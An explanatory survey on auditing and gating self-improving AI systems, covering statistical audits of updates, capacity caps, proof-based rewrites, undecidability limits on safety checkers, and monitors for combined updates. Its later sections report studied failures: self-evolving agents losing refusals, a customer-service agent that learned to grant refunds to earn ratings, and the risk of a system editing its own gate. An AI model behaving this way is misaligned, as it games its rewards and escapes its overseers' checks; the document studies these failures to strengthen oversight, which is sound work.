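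Ajarra and Basu adapt this measure to statistical parity by counting labellings as the same if they give the same difference in approval rates between the two groups. For example, with two women and one man, a model can approve 0%, 50% or 100% of the women and 0% or 100% of the men. The eight possible labellings therefore produce only five differences (0, ±50 and ±100 percentage points). The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count. Ajarra and Basu prove that a class is weakly auditable if and only if its SP dimension is finite, and that the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to this dimension divided by ε².

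Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that the audit saves little over ordinary learning, since it needs as many samples as learning a model from the class, up to constant factors. They also conclude that no class with infinite VC dimension can be audited in this way. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, reaches a related result for manipulation-proof audits. If a platform's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions estimates statistical parity better than random sampling. In experiments with popular models, those with larger capacity were also harder to audit robustly.

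Auditing after the update avoids this difficulty. An auditor who measures one finished model needs about 1,480 applicants from each group for the same accuracy, however complicated the model is. An advance audit is therefore worth doing when a company expects many updates from a simple class, and when fresh data are hard to get.

### The experiments on future updates

Ajarra and Basu tested their method on records of US criminal defendants and of school students. The current model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to reach a decision. The declared updates were either small neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees. Neither class can be listed in full, so the researchers drew a fixed number of models from each and measured what share of them preserved the gap.

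In the two experiments with a reported true share, 7.5% and 12.5% of updates left the gap unchanged, so approving either class as a whole would have let through mostly updates that changed it. With 1,000 decisions from the current model, the method estimated this share to within half a percentage point in all four combinations of data and update class.

The estimates of the gap itself were less accurate. Ajarra and Basu write that the errors stayed below their tolerance of 0.005, but their summary of results at 1,000 decisions lists errors of 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students. An accurate share also doesn't prove that the method picked the right models, because wrongly included and wrongly excluded models can cancel out. The share also depends on how the researchers draw the models, a choice they call largely arbitrary. To know whether tonight's model is acceptable, a company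 still has to measure that model.

### Limiting everything a system can become

A lender can decide which updates to declare, but a self-modifying system extends its own list of updates because each edit it adopts can make further edits possible. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang et al.) therefore considers every model that the system could reach under its own rule for adopting edits.

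With capacity measured by the VC dimension, they prove that learning theory's guarantee of near-best predictions, whatever the source of the data, survives if and only if

VC dimension of everything reachable ≤ K, for some finite K.

The learner in their example sorts points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative, and it keeps raising the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so polynomials of degree d can label any d + 1 points in every possible way. With 100 examples, a polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels perfectly, even ones chosen by coin tosses, so a perfect score gives no information about the next example. If the system caps the degree at 10, the VC dimension never exceeds 11 and the guarantee holds.

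The proof in one direction uses a known result. If the VC dimension is at most K, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error of every reachable model is within

ε = c × √[(K + ln(1/δ)) / n]

of its true error, where n is the number of examples and c is a constant. In the other direction, if the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of inputs that the reachable models can label in every way. The labels the system has seen then put no limit on the ones it hasn't.

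A cap on capacity must apply to all the models the system can reach, taken together. A system that holds one fixed program at a time has a VC dimension of zero at every moment, because a single program can label each input in only one way. If its edits can eventually produce any program, the set of reachable programs has unbounded VC dimension. An auditor who checked the capacity of each version separately would find nothing wrong.

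Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two conditions. The system accepts a candidate only if it belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K, and if

validation error of candidate ≤ validation error of incumbent − (2ε + τ).

Each measured error can be off by ε, so a difference of up to 2ε could be due to chance. With the extra margin τ, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 points, the system can accept at most ten edits.

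The rule lets the system reuse the same validation data for any number of edits, because Wang and colleagues' bound already covers every model in the family. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead gives each attempt a stricter error level than the one before. The family, the cap and the margins must be fixed before anyone sees the validation data.

The drawback is a demanding test. With polynomials up to degree 10, 10,000 validation examples, δ = 0.05 and the constant c taken as 1, ε is about 3.7 points. To be accepted, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent's score by about 7.5 points plus τ.

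### Could anyone declare an agent's updates?

A lender could declare "any logistic regression on these ten inputs", a class with a VC dimension of 11. The company with the bug-fixing agent could list the files the agent may edit, but would struggle to say what versions of the agent those edits can produce. Ajarra and Basu suggest that their method would suit language models, which change often, but leave this to future work.

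Limiting the length of the editable text does cap K. A class needs at least 2ᵏ models to label k inputs in every possible way, so the VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. If the agent may edit only 1,000 characters of instructions, at eight bits each, it can reach at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ versions. K is then at most 8,000, provided that everything else is fixed and each version always gives the same result on the same task.

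That cap is valid but too high to be useful. For Wang and colleagues' rule to accept even a 2-point gain, ε would have to be below 1 point, which would require about 80 million test tasks with c = 1. The Statistical Gödel Machine's worst case for a first edit with a gain of that size was 59,000 tasks, so the company could test hundreds of edits separately with less data. If the agent could edit a megabyte of code, Wang and colleagues' rule would require about 80 billion tasks. If an edit let the agent download software from a website, the cap would no longer hold, because the agent could run code outside the text the company had counted.

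Every real computer has limited memory, so what a system can reach is always finite, and so is its VC dimension. The practical danger is that this capacity, though finite, becomes too large for the available data. Even then the system may work well. Wang and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case bounds predict. But without the cap, there is no longer a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data.

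Both theories also assume that future cases resemble the sample. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply to the lender are salaried, and the rest are self-employed. The current model approves 60% of salaried applicants and 40% of the self-employed, whatever their sex. A declared update approves 80% and 20%. Both approve half of the men and half of the women, so the gap is zero and the update is in the prospect class. If the share of salaried men then rises to 70%, the current model's gap becomes 4 points and the update's becomes 12, even though the auditor's calculation was correct for the old applicants.

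If the declared class is wrong, the audit may not apply. A lender that declares random forests and later installs a neural network is using a model the auditor didn't consider. Software can reject an update of an undeclared type, but only if the declaration is precise enough to check. Wang and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness, because a system that can edit its own gate can remove the cap. They require that the gate stay fixed or that every edit to it preserve the cap. They acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of how to protect the gate.

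The owner may also give false answers during the audit. In Ajarra and Basu's later paper, the auditor handles this by asking about several similar cases and taking the most common reply. For an audit of 1,000 questions with δ = 0.05, their formula requires 34 replies per question if up to 10% of replies may be wrong, and 530 if up to 40% may be. The method fails once half of the replies can be wrong, so it does not protect against an owner who falsifies every answer.

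An advance audit becomes practical for the bug-fixing agent if the company has the agent choose from a fixed menu instead of editing itself freely. Suppose the menu has 20 prompts, five sets of tools and three time limits, which makes 300 configurations. About 1,900 randomly drawn tasks are enough to measure the success rate, or the rate of unauthorised actions, of all 300 to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The company can store the tasks and run each configuration on them only when the agent first asks to use it. The agent could then switch freely among the configurations that passed, but it could never adopt a prompt that wasn't on the menu.

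## What can be proved about a change, and what can no procedure decide?

Measuring a menu of configurations, like any statistical test, leaves some chance of error. A mathematical proof that a change is good would remove that chance, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. Researchers have designed systems that change themselves only after proving that the change is good. They have also proved that some questions about changes cannot be answered by any general method.

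### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part works on the task by any ordinary method. The other, the proof searcher, goes through possible rewrites of the whole program, including the searcher itself, together with possible proofs that they help. The proofs start from axioms (statements taken as true) about the hardware, the environment, the rewards and costs, and the program's own initial code. The machine carries out a rewrite only after it has proved that

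expected future reward if it makes this rewrite now > expected future reward if it leaves its code as it is.

Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code, it must prove that making the change now is better than waiting. The proof has to account for everything the unchanged program might do later, including finding a better rewrite as it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available given its axioms and resources, not merely better than the present code.

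A machine like this might prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists in fewer steps. To prove something similar about the bug-fixing agent, the machine would need axioms describing which bugs people will report and how a language model with billions of weights responds to a new prompt. This practical difficulty led Wu and colleagues to use a statistical test instead of a proof.

Some improvements cannot be proved beneficial even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. He argues that people could not do much about them either, but people often adopt unproved improvements because they did well in tests.

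### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

Proving that a sorting routine works is easier than proving that a successor will make good decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors built much like themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. The simplest version of such an agent runs into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

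Suppose the parent and the successor both reason from the same axioms, T, and take an action only after proving from T that it is safe. The parent might try to prove that the successor is safe as follows:

1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it can't establish step 2. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, applies to any statement S and any consistent system T that includes arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove step 2 for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, which a consistent system can't do.

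The parent could still prove the successor's actions safe one at a time. But it would have to know them in advance, and a successor is useful largely because it can handle situations the parent has not worked out. The Gödel machine has the same problem if it tries to replace its proof searcher, because it would have to show that the rewrites a new searcher approves will be good.

One partial repair gives the parent stronger axioms than its successor. If the parent's axioms are T plus the statement "whatever T proves is true", it can trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor can't trust a copy of itself, so its own successor must use weaker axioms still. A lineage that starts with a hundred such extra statements loses one per generation and runs out after a hundred generations.

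Another repair is to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about such preservation for idealised agents that maximise expected utility. An engineer can also avoid the problem by proving something that does not depend on the successor's reasoning, for example that the software around it blocks all network access.

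### How many good changes can a cautious gate accept?

Without a proof that a change is safe, a gate must rely on evidence, and an unsafe change can produce the same evidence as a safe one. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates how many safe changes such a gate can accept while accepting almost no unsafe ones.

Suppose the gate gives every change a score. Safe changes score higher on average, but the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, and the curves overlap. The separation, Δ, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The gate accepts any change above a threshold, so a higher threshold excludes more unsafe changes and also more safe ones. If the gate accepts a fraction δ of the unsafe changes, the largest fraction of safe changes it can accept is

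Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At a separation of 1, a gate that accepts 5% of unsafe changes can accept 26% of safe ones. If it accepts 1% of unsafe changes, it can accept 9% of safe ones. If it accepts no unsafe changes at all, it can't accept any safe ones, because an unsafe change could have earned any score that a safe one gets.

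For a series of N changes, let B be the sum of the gate's false-acceptance rates. Scrivens proves that the gate does best by spreading B evenly, so the most safe changes it can accept, on average, is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

For a million changes with B = 1 and Δ = 1, Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and the share of the bell curve below that is 0.0000872. The gate can therefore accept about 87 safe changes in a million. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, and concludes that self-improving systems need proofs instead of classifiers.

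The figure of 87 depends heavily on the separation, which a gate can increase by collecting more evidence about each change. Averaging 25 independent observations keeps the averages of the two curves the same distance apart but makes both curves five times narrower, so a separation of 1 becomes 5.

| Independent observations per change | Separation | Safe changes accepted per million, at most |
|---|---|---|
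| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 3 | 39,800 |
| 16 | 4 | 226,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 597,000 |

With 25 observations, the testing gate could accept more safe changes than the proving gate in Scrivens's comparison. Accepting half of all safe changes would take about 23 observations per change in a series of a million changes, and about 36 in a series of a billion. The low limit on how many safe changes the testing gate can accept therefore comes from fixing the amount of evidence per change, not from relying on tests.

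More evidence can be hard to gather, though. The observations have to be independent, such as runs on fresh tasks, because examining the same weights again adds nothing. The starting separation may also be well below 1. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 for changes to the controllers of three simulated robots. If each observation provided only that much separation, reaching 5 would take about 3,000 to 7,200 observations. The formula also assumes that test scores follow a bell curve even in its extreme tails, which real scores may not do.

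### Must a safe system eventually stop improving?

Scrivens also considers an endless series of changes. If the false-acceptance rate falls as 1/n^p for any p above 1, and the separation stays fixed, the gate will accept only a finite number of safe changes on average. This result may not hold for slower schedules. Scrivens gives the example of 1/(n ln² n), which is about the rate at which Sengupta's error levels fall.

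Wu and colleagues make a narrower claim. Suppose that no evidence the gate can collect in one attempt is more than C times as likely for a good candidate as for a useless one. If the gate would accept a useless candidate at attempt k with probability at most αₖ, it accepts a good one with probability at most C × αₖ. Adding this up over all attempts gives

average number of acceptances over the system's whole life ≤ C × δ,

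where δ is the risk budget. With C = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the gate would accept 50 changes on average at most, and then no more.

The limit can be too high to matter. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, the gate received up to 512 yes-or-no observations per attempt, for which their general bound on C is 2⁵¹². They state that their result does not show that every safe system must stop improving. It may not apply to a gate that collects more evidence for later attempts or has a valid way of sharing evidence between attempts.

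### Accepting only changes inside a region proved safe

Scrivens's proving gate starts from a version of the system that is already known to be safe with some margin. Suppose a robot controller keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. Suppose also that changing the controller's weights by a distance d never shifts the robot's path by more than L × d. The number L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast one quantity can change with another. Any new version whose weights are closer to the original than

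r = m / L

shifts the path by less than m, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in those scenarios. The gate only has to measure how far the weights have moved.

For a controller with 240 weights, Scrivens measured a margin of 0.326 and estimated L at 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes it received, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

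Those changes were about thirty times smaller than the ones Scrivens used to test classifiers. The gate accepted no changes of the size used for the classifiers. The figure of 500,000 in a million also depends on changes being so small that half of them fall inside the region. The system can go further by moving to the edge of the region, measuring the margin again and drawing a new region there. Ten rounds of this improved the controller's performance by 10.4%.

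The guarantee holds only if L is an upper limit. Scrivens proved limits for controllers of up to 17,408 weights, but at the largest size the proved value was about 770 times the estimated one, which shrinks the region by the same factor. An experiment on a robot arm with added obstacles used estimated values, and one of its five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with LoRA training of 147,456 added weights. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the region passed. This is weak evidence for three reasons:

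- Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, which does not rule out a worse direction among so many dimensions.
- Of the 100 changes tested outside the region, 92 were also safe, so most changes would have passed wherever the gate drew the boundary.
- A model can predict text well and still give harmful answers.

A larger test, on the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, used a more relevant standard, but at first checked it with only ten adversarial prompts. Scrivens reports that the gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps by distance alone, and that the model passed the ten-prompt check at the other 42. When Scrivens repeated the training with a fifty-prompt check, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version did not meet the standard. If the test used to establish a safe starting point is unreliable, the region is unreliable too.

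### A candidate that defeats every gate

No automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be right about every possible change, even with no limits on evidence or computing time. Moser and colleagues proved this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

Their standard of quality is very simple. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the incumbent. A perfect gate would accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof shows that assuming such a gate exists leads to a contradiction:

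1. Take an incumbent that outputs 0. Its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that runs the gate on the incumbent and on the candidate's own code. If the gate's decision is "accept", the candidate outputs 0. If the decision is "reject", it outputs 1.
3. The candidate always stops, because the gate always stops.
4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and scores 0. It is not an improvement, so the gate was wrong.
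5. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1 and scores 1. It is an improvement, so the gate was wrong again.

Step 2 requires a program that can use its own code as data. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The argument also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts the candidate, and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

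Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic procedure can always find one improvement in a list of candidates, even though this is easier than judging all of them. The list may contain a candidate that is good only if the procedure doesn't choose it. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

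Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third for every pair of programs. Because it always stops, it can use only finitely many sequences of tosses on any pair. An ordinary program could run through all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out. This doesn't affect the statistical guarantees of Wu and colleagues, because they allow the gate to miss improvements.

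### When the guarantees return

The contradiction disappears if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the system may propose at most B candidates, with a time limit for producing each one. A gate can then run the current program and every candidate for T steps and choose a candidate that scores higher than the current program, if there is one. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always stops, chooses only candidates that improve the timed score, and finds an improvement whenever one exists among the candidates.

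The self-referring candidate fails here because it has to run the gate, and the gate runs the candidate for T steps. The gate therefore needs more than T steps to decide, so the candidate runs out of time before it gets the decision and scores 0.

Test suites with time limits already work roughly this way. Their guarantee covers only the timed score, and Moser and colleagues show that a series of accepted changes can raise that score while true quality falls. If the score depends on an unpredictable environment, the gate also requires exact probabilities, which a company rarely has.

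### Rice's theorem and later versions

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classical result from 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has the property.

No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, because that would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program. Suppose a safety checker could always decide whether a program ever deletes a database. To find out whether program M stops, someone could write a new program that runs M in isolation and then deletes a database. The new program deletes a database exactly if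 M stops, so the checker would also decide whether M stops.

Software can always decide whether an edit touches more than 12 files or changes a protected one. These are properties of a program's text, to which Rice's theorem does not apply. Advance limits on files can therefore be checked exactly, but no exact check exists for a general limit on what an edit may cause.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to later versions. A fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and the question is whether the successor will have the same safety status as the original. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can answer this for every program, under three conditions:

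- The successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

"Keeps its safety status" is then itself a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow from the theorem. Suppose "safe" means that a program always answers, and the rule adds 1 to every answer but makes a program stop answering if it gives different answers to the inputs 0 and 1. This rule meets all three conditions. A program that answers 5 to every input becomes one that always answers 6, then 7, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is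 easy to prove that every later version will answer. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it leaves room for proofs about particular systems.

### What finite rules can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines a gatekeeper that reads a program's code before the program runs. Every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows which verdicts such evidence could support whenever they are true.

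| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, judged over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

A finite record can show that a program broke the first rule, because the program performs the forbidden action at a particular step. Such a record may never be enough to show that the program complies, since a program that has behaved well for a million steps could misbehave at the next one. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November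 2026.

The safe programs that a rulebook misses need not be huge. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program misses a safe program about as long as the rulebook's own checking software. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying the program would therefore make it unsafe, so the rulebook never certifies it, the search never succeeds, and the program stays harmless.

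With a time limit, every case can be decided, but not always quickly. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what a program does within T steps needs close to T steps on some programs. No fast check can therefore be right about every program, and in the worst case the company might as well run the program in a sandbox for the full time. Finite memory does not help much either, because a machine with m bits has 2ᵐ possible states, and checking some programs takes about that many steps.

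The failures in the theorems come from programs written to defeat the checker. Ordinary programs are far easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program at every length. However, random programs are a poor model of a self-modifying agent's edits, because the agent may learn to predict its gate's decisions.

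### What a gate can still guarantee

These theorems rule out a general procedure that always decides and is always right. A gate can still be right about every change it accepts if it may reject uncertain cases. The Gödel machine, for example, makes no rewrite without a proof. But Moser and colleagues show that, for their measure of quality, any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements.

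Pérez-Acle describes a gate that is still achievable. The company first decides which programs the gate must accept. The gate then needs a checkable list that contains all of those programs and no forbidden ones, and it may accept or reject any other program. The Linux kernel uses such a gate for small add-on programs called eBPF programs. It runs only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. In another method, proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof, which is usually easier to check than to find.

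The wording of a requirement also affects how easily it can be confirmed. It is easier to confirm that a program calls the audit system before it writes any file than to confirm that it never writes a harmful file. A finite record of the program's run can show that the call came first, and nothing the program does later can change that.

The company with the bug-fixing agent might want to guarantee that no new skill sends customer data to an outside website. No checker could decide this correctly for every program. But the company could require the agent to write its skills in a small language with no loops, in which every command that uses the network names the site it contacts. Software could then check each skill completely and send any skill written another way to a person. For skills written as English instructions, whose effect depends on the model, the company could run the agent in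 a sandbox that blocks all sites except those on an approved list. The agent would lose some harmless skills, and the guarantee would still depend on the sandbox working and on the approved sites not passing the data on.

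## Can changes that each pass review add up to a failure?

Most gates test one change at a time. A system can pass every test and still end up worse than it began. Small losses can add up, two changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, or the gate's score can fail to reflect the loss.

### Small losses that add up

If a gate accepts any edit that lowers an agent's success rate by no more than 1 percentage point, an agent that starts at 80% can fall to 60% after 20 edits that each pass. Rule 4 of the sample policy for the bug-fixing agent has the same flaw. It allows a drop of 0.03 per edit, so 20 edits could take the hidden score from 0.68 to 0.08.

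The name for this problem, bio-creep, comes from drug trials. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, explains how it arises. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B. Drug C may still be clearly worse than drug A, and neither trial would reveal it.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a manufacturer that repeatedly proposes updates to a diagnostic model. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Every update was acceptable compared with the previous model, but every two updates lowered both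 measures by 1.25 points.

| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Accept everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the latest model led to a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, because a model that has risen well above the original can lose most of its gains and still pass. Comparing it with every approved model worked in both simulations. This policy also had an error budget, which kept the expected number of bad approvals in any fifteen rounds below 0.2.

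The strictest policy is slower to approve good updates. When every proposed model really was 4 points better than the one in use, its specificity averaged 75.3% over the run, compared with 77.0% for the policy that looked only at the latest model. The strictest policy also needs stable conditions. In a simulation where the models' relative quality kept changing over time, it ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have had 77.3%.

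### Safe changes that are unsafe together

A loss can also appear all at once, when a new edit combines with an earlier one. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose rules let members of an authorised group use any listed bank account. One update to its prompt adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to its memory adds an account called BoA to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to BoA, but together they do.

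To find such cases, the researchers ran an agent on the same request in four configurations: with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do the task with either update alone. An eligible pair failed if the agent acted unsafely with both updates present. For sets of three updates, all seven smaller configurations had to be safe. The updates changed memory, prompts, skills and tools. They came from published self-improvement methods, and none was designed as an attack.

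| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible sets of three | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 18 failures in the last column would have passed a gate that tested every update and every pair.

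These results show that such failures happen, but not how often to expect them. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B. The AgentDojo pairs came from only eleven updates, tested on 60 versions of a single request to calculate a refund. Every pair included the same new tool, so that tool could have caused all 22 failures. The failure rate on Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, was about a tenth as high. Zhang and colleagues say they were not estimating how common the problem is in deployed systems.

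Testing all combinations in advance soon becomes impractical. If an agent has n memories, n prompts or skills, and n tools, the number of combinations that draw on at least two of these kinds, with at most one item of each, is

3n² + n³.

The number of combinations is 1,300 for n = 10 and about 1.03 million for n = 100. Each new tool adds n² + 2n combinations, or 10,200 when n = 100. Running each combination once is also not enough, because two edits may not affect each other until a request involves both.

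The researchers therefore built a monitor that checks combinations as they arise. It keeps a map of the memories, prompts, skills and tools that might affect one another. When an update arrives, the software proposes new links near the parts already on the map, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. The monitor also tracks which parts are active during each of the agent's actions. If every part of a mapped combination is active, a safety checker evaluates the action before it takes effect.

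On AgentDojo, the monitor reduced the failures from 22 to 2, while a checker that examined every action left 1. The monitor checked only a third of the actions and added 32.5 seconds per task, compared with 103.9 for the checker that examined them all. But the monitor can't catch a combination that is missing from its map. Its checker also relied on the benchmark's definition of a safety violation, and a company would have to write such a definition for its own work.

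### A score that rises while quality falls

In the examples so far, comparing the right versions or testing the right combination could in principle have caught the problem. Neither helps if the score itself is wrong. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the score and lower true quality.

Suppose an agent has ten tasks and the grader stops each one after 60 seconds. The original version can solve all ten but needs 90 seconds for each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast on one task but unable to do another.

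| Updates accepted | Solved within 60 seconds (the score) | Solved in 90 seconds | Not solved | Tasks it can really solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With 2k tasks, k updates can raise the score from 0 to k while true quality falls from 2k to k. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the gate measures the score correctly every time, so repeating the test would not reveal the decline. Comparing each version with the original would not reveal it either, because the original has the lowest score.

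A grader that waited 90 seconds would reveal the loss immediately. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how quickly quality could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these checks.

A score can also leave out safety. *DoppelVet* includes a small simulated world where an agent must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The gate uses only the reward for arriving and the number of steps. Four updates gave identical results on both, but two disturbed the sushi, so no threshold on those numbers could separate the safe updates from the unsafe ones.

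The paper's side-by-side comparison nearly eliminated safety losses in simulated worlds like this one, while keeping 89.6% of the safe updates. It helped much less in realistic customer-service conversations, where the number with a policy violation fell from 40 to 34 out of 176.

Even a sensible score may be a poor predictor of performance on new tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that the results a system used to choose its updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. A more cautious rule for accepting updates led to fewer visible losses but did not make the judgements more accurate.

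### What happens without an attacker

Several groups have tested whether self-improvement makes agents less safe when nobody tampers with what they learn. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this "misevolution" and looks for it in models, memory, tools and workflows.

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of fixing bugs and saving lessons from its work. In another experiment, AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for ordinary programming problems, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three solutions and combined them into one answer. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one, even though the workflow looked harmless.

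Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When two models trained themselves on coding problems they had invented, their safety fell slowly over 200 steps, as measured by tests every ten steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. An audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. This was one agent tested on ten questions, so the result doesn't show how common sudden failures are.

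The study's results on tools are weaker evidence about change over time. Agents that created a tool and then reused it acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but the researchers did not compare them with agents that built a new tool for each task.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test of memory in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Agents built on seven models saved lessons from harmless tasks only and then received harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before on all three benchmarks. On a benchmark of web tasks, for example, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

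In a version of the experiment where agents kept learning as they worked, memory raised GPT-4o's share to 51%, while extra instructions of the same length raised it only to 38%, so longer prompts alone did not account for the increase. The saved lessons mostly described how to complete tasks and seldom described when to refuse. In tests every 20 steps, the agents did not return to their original level of safety. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

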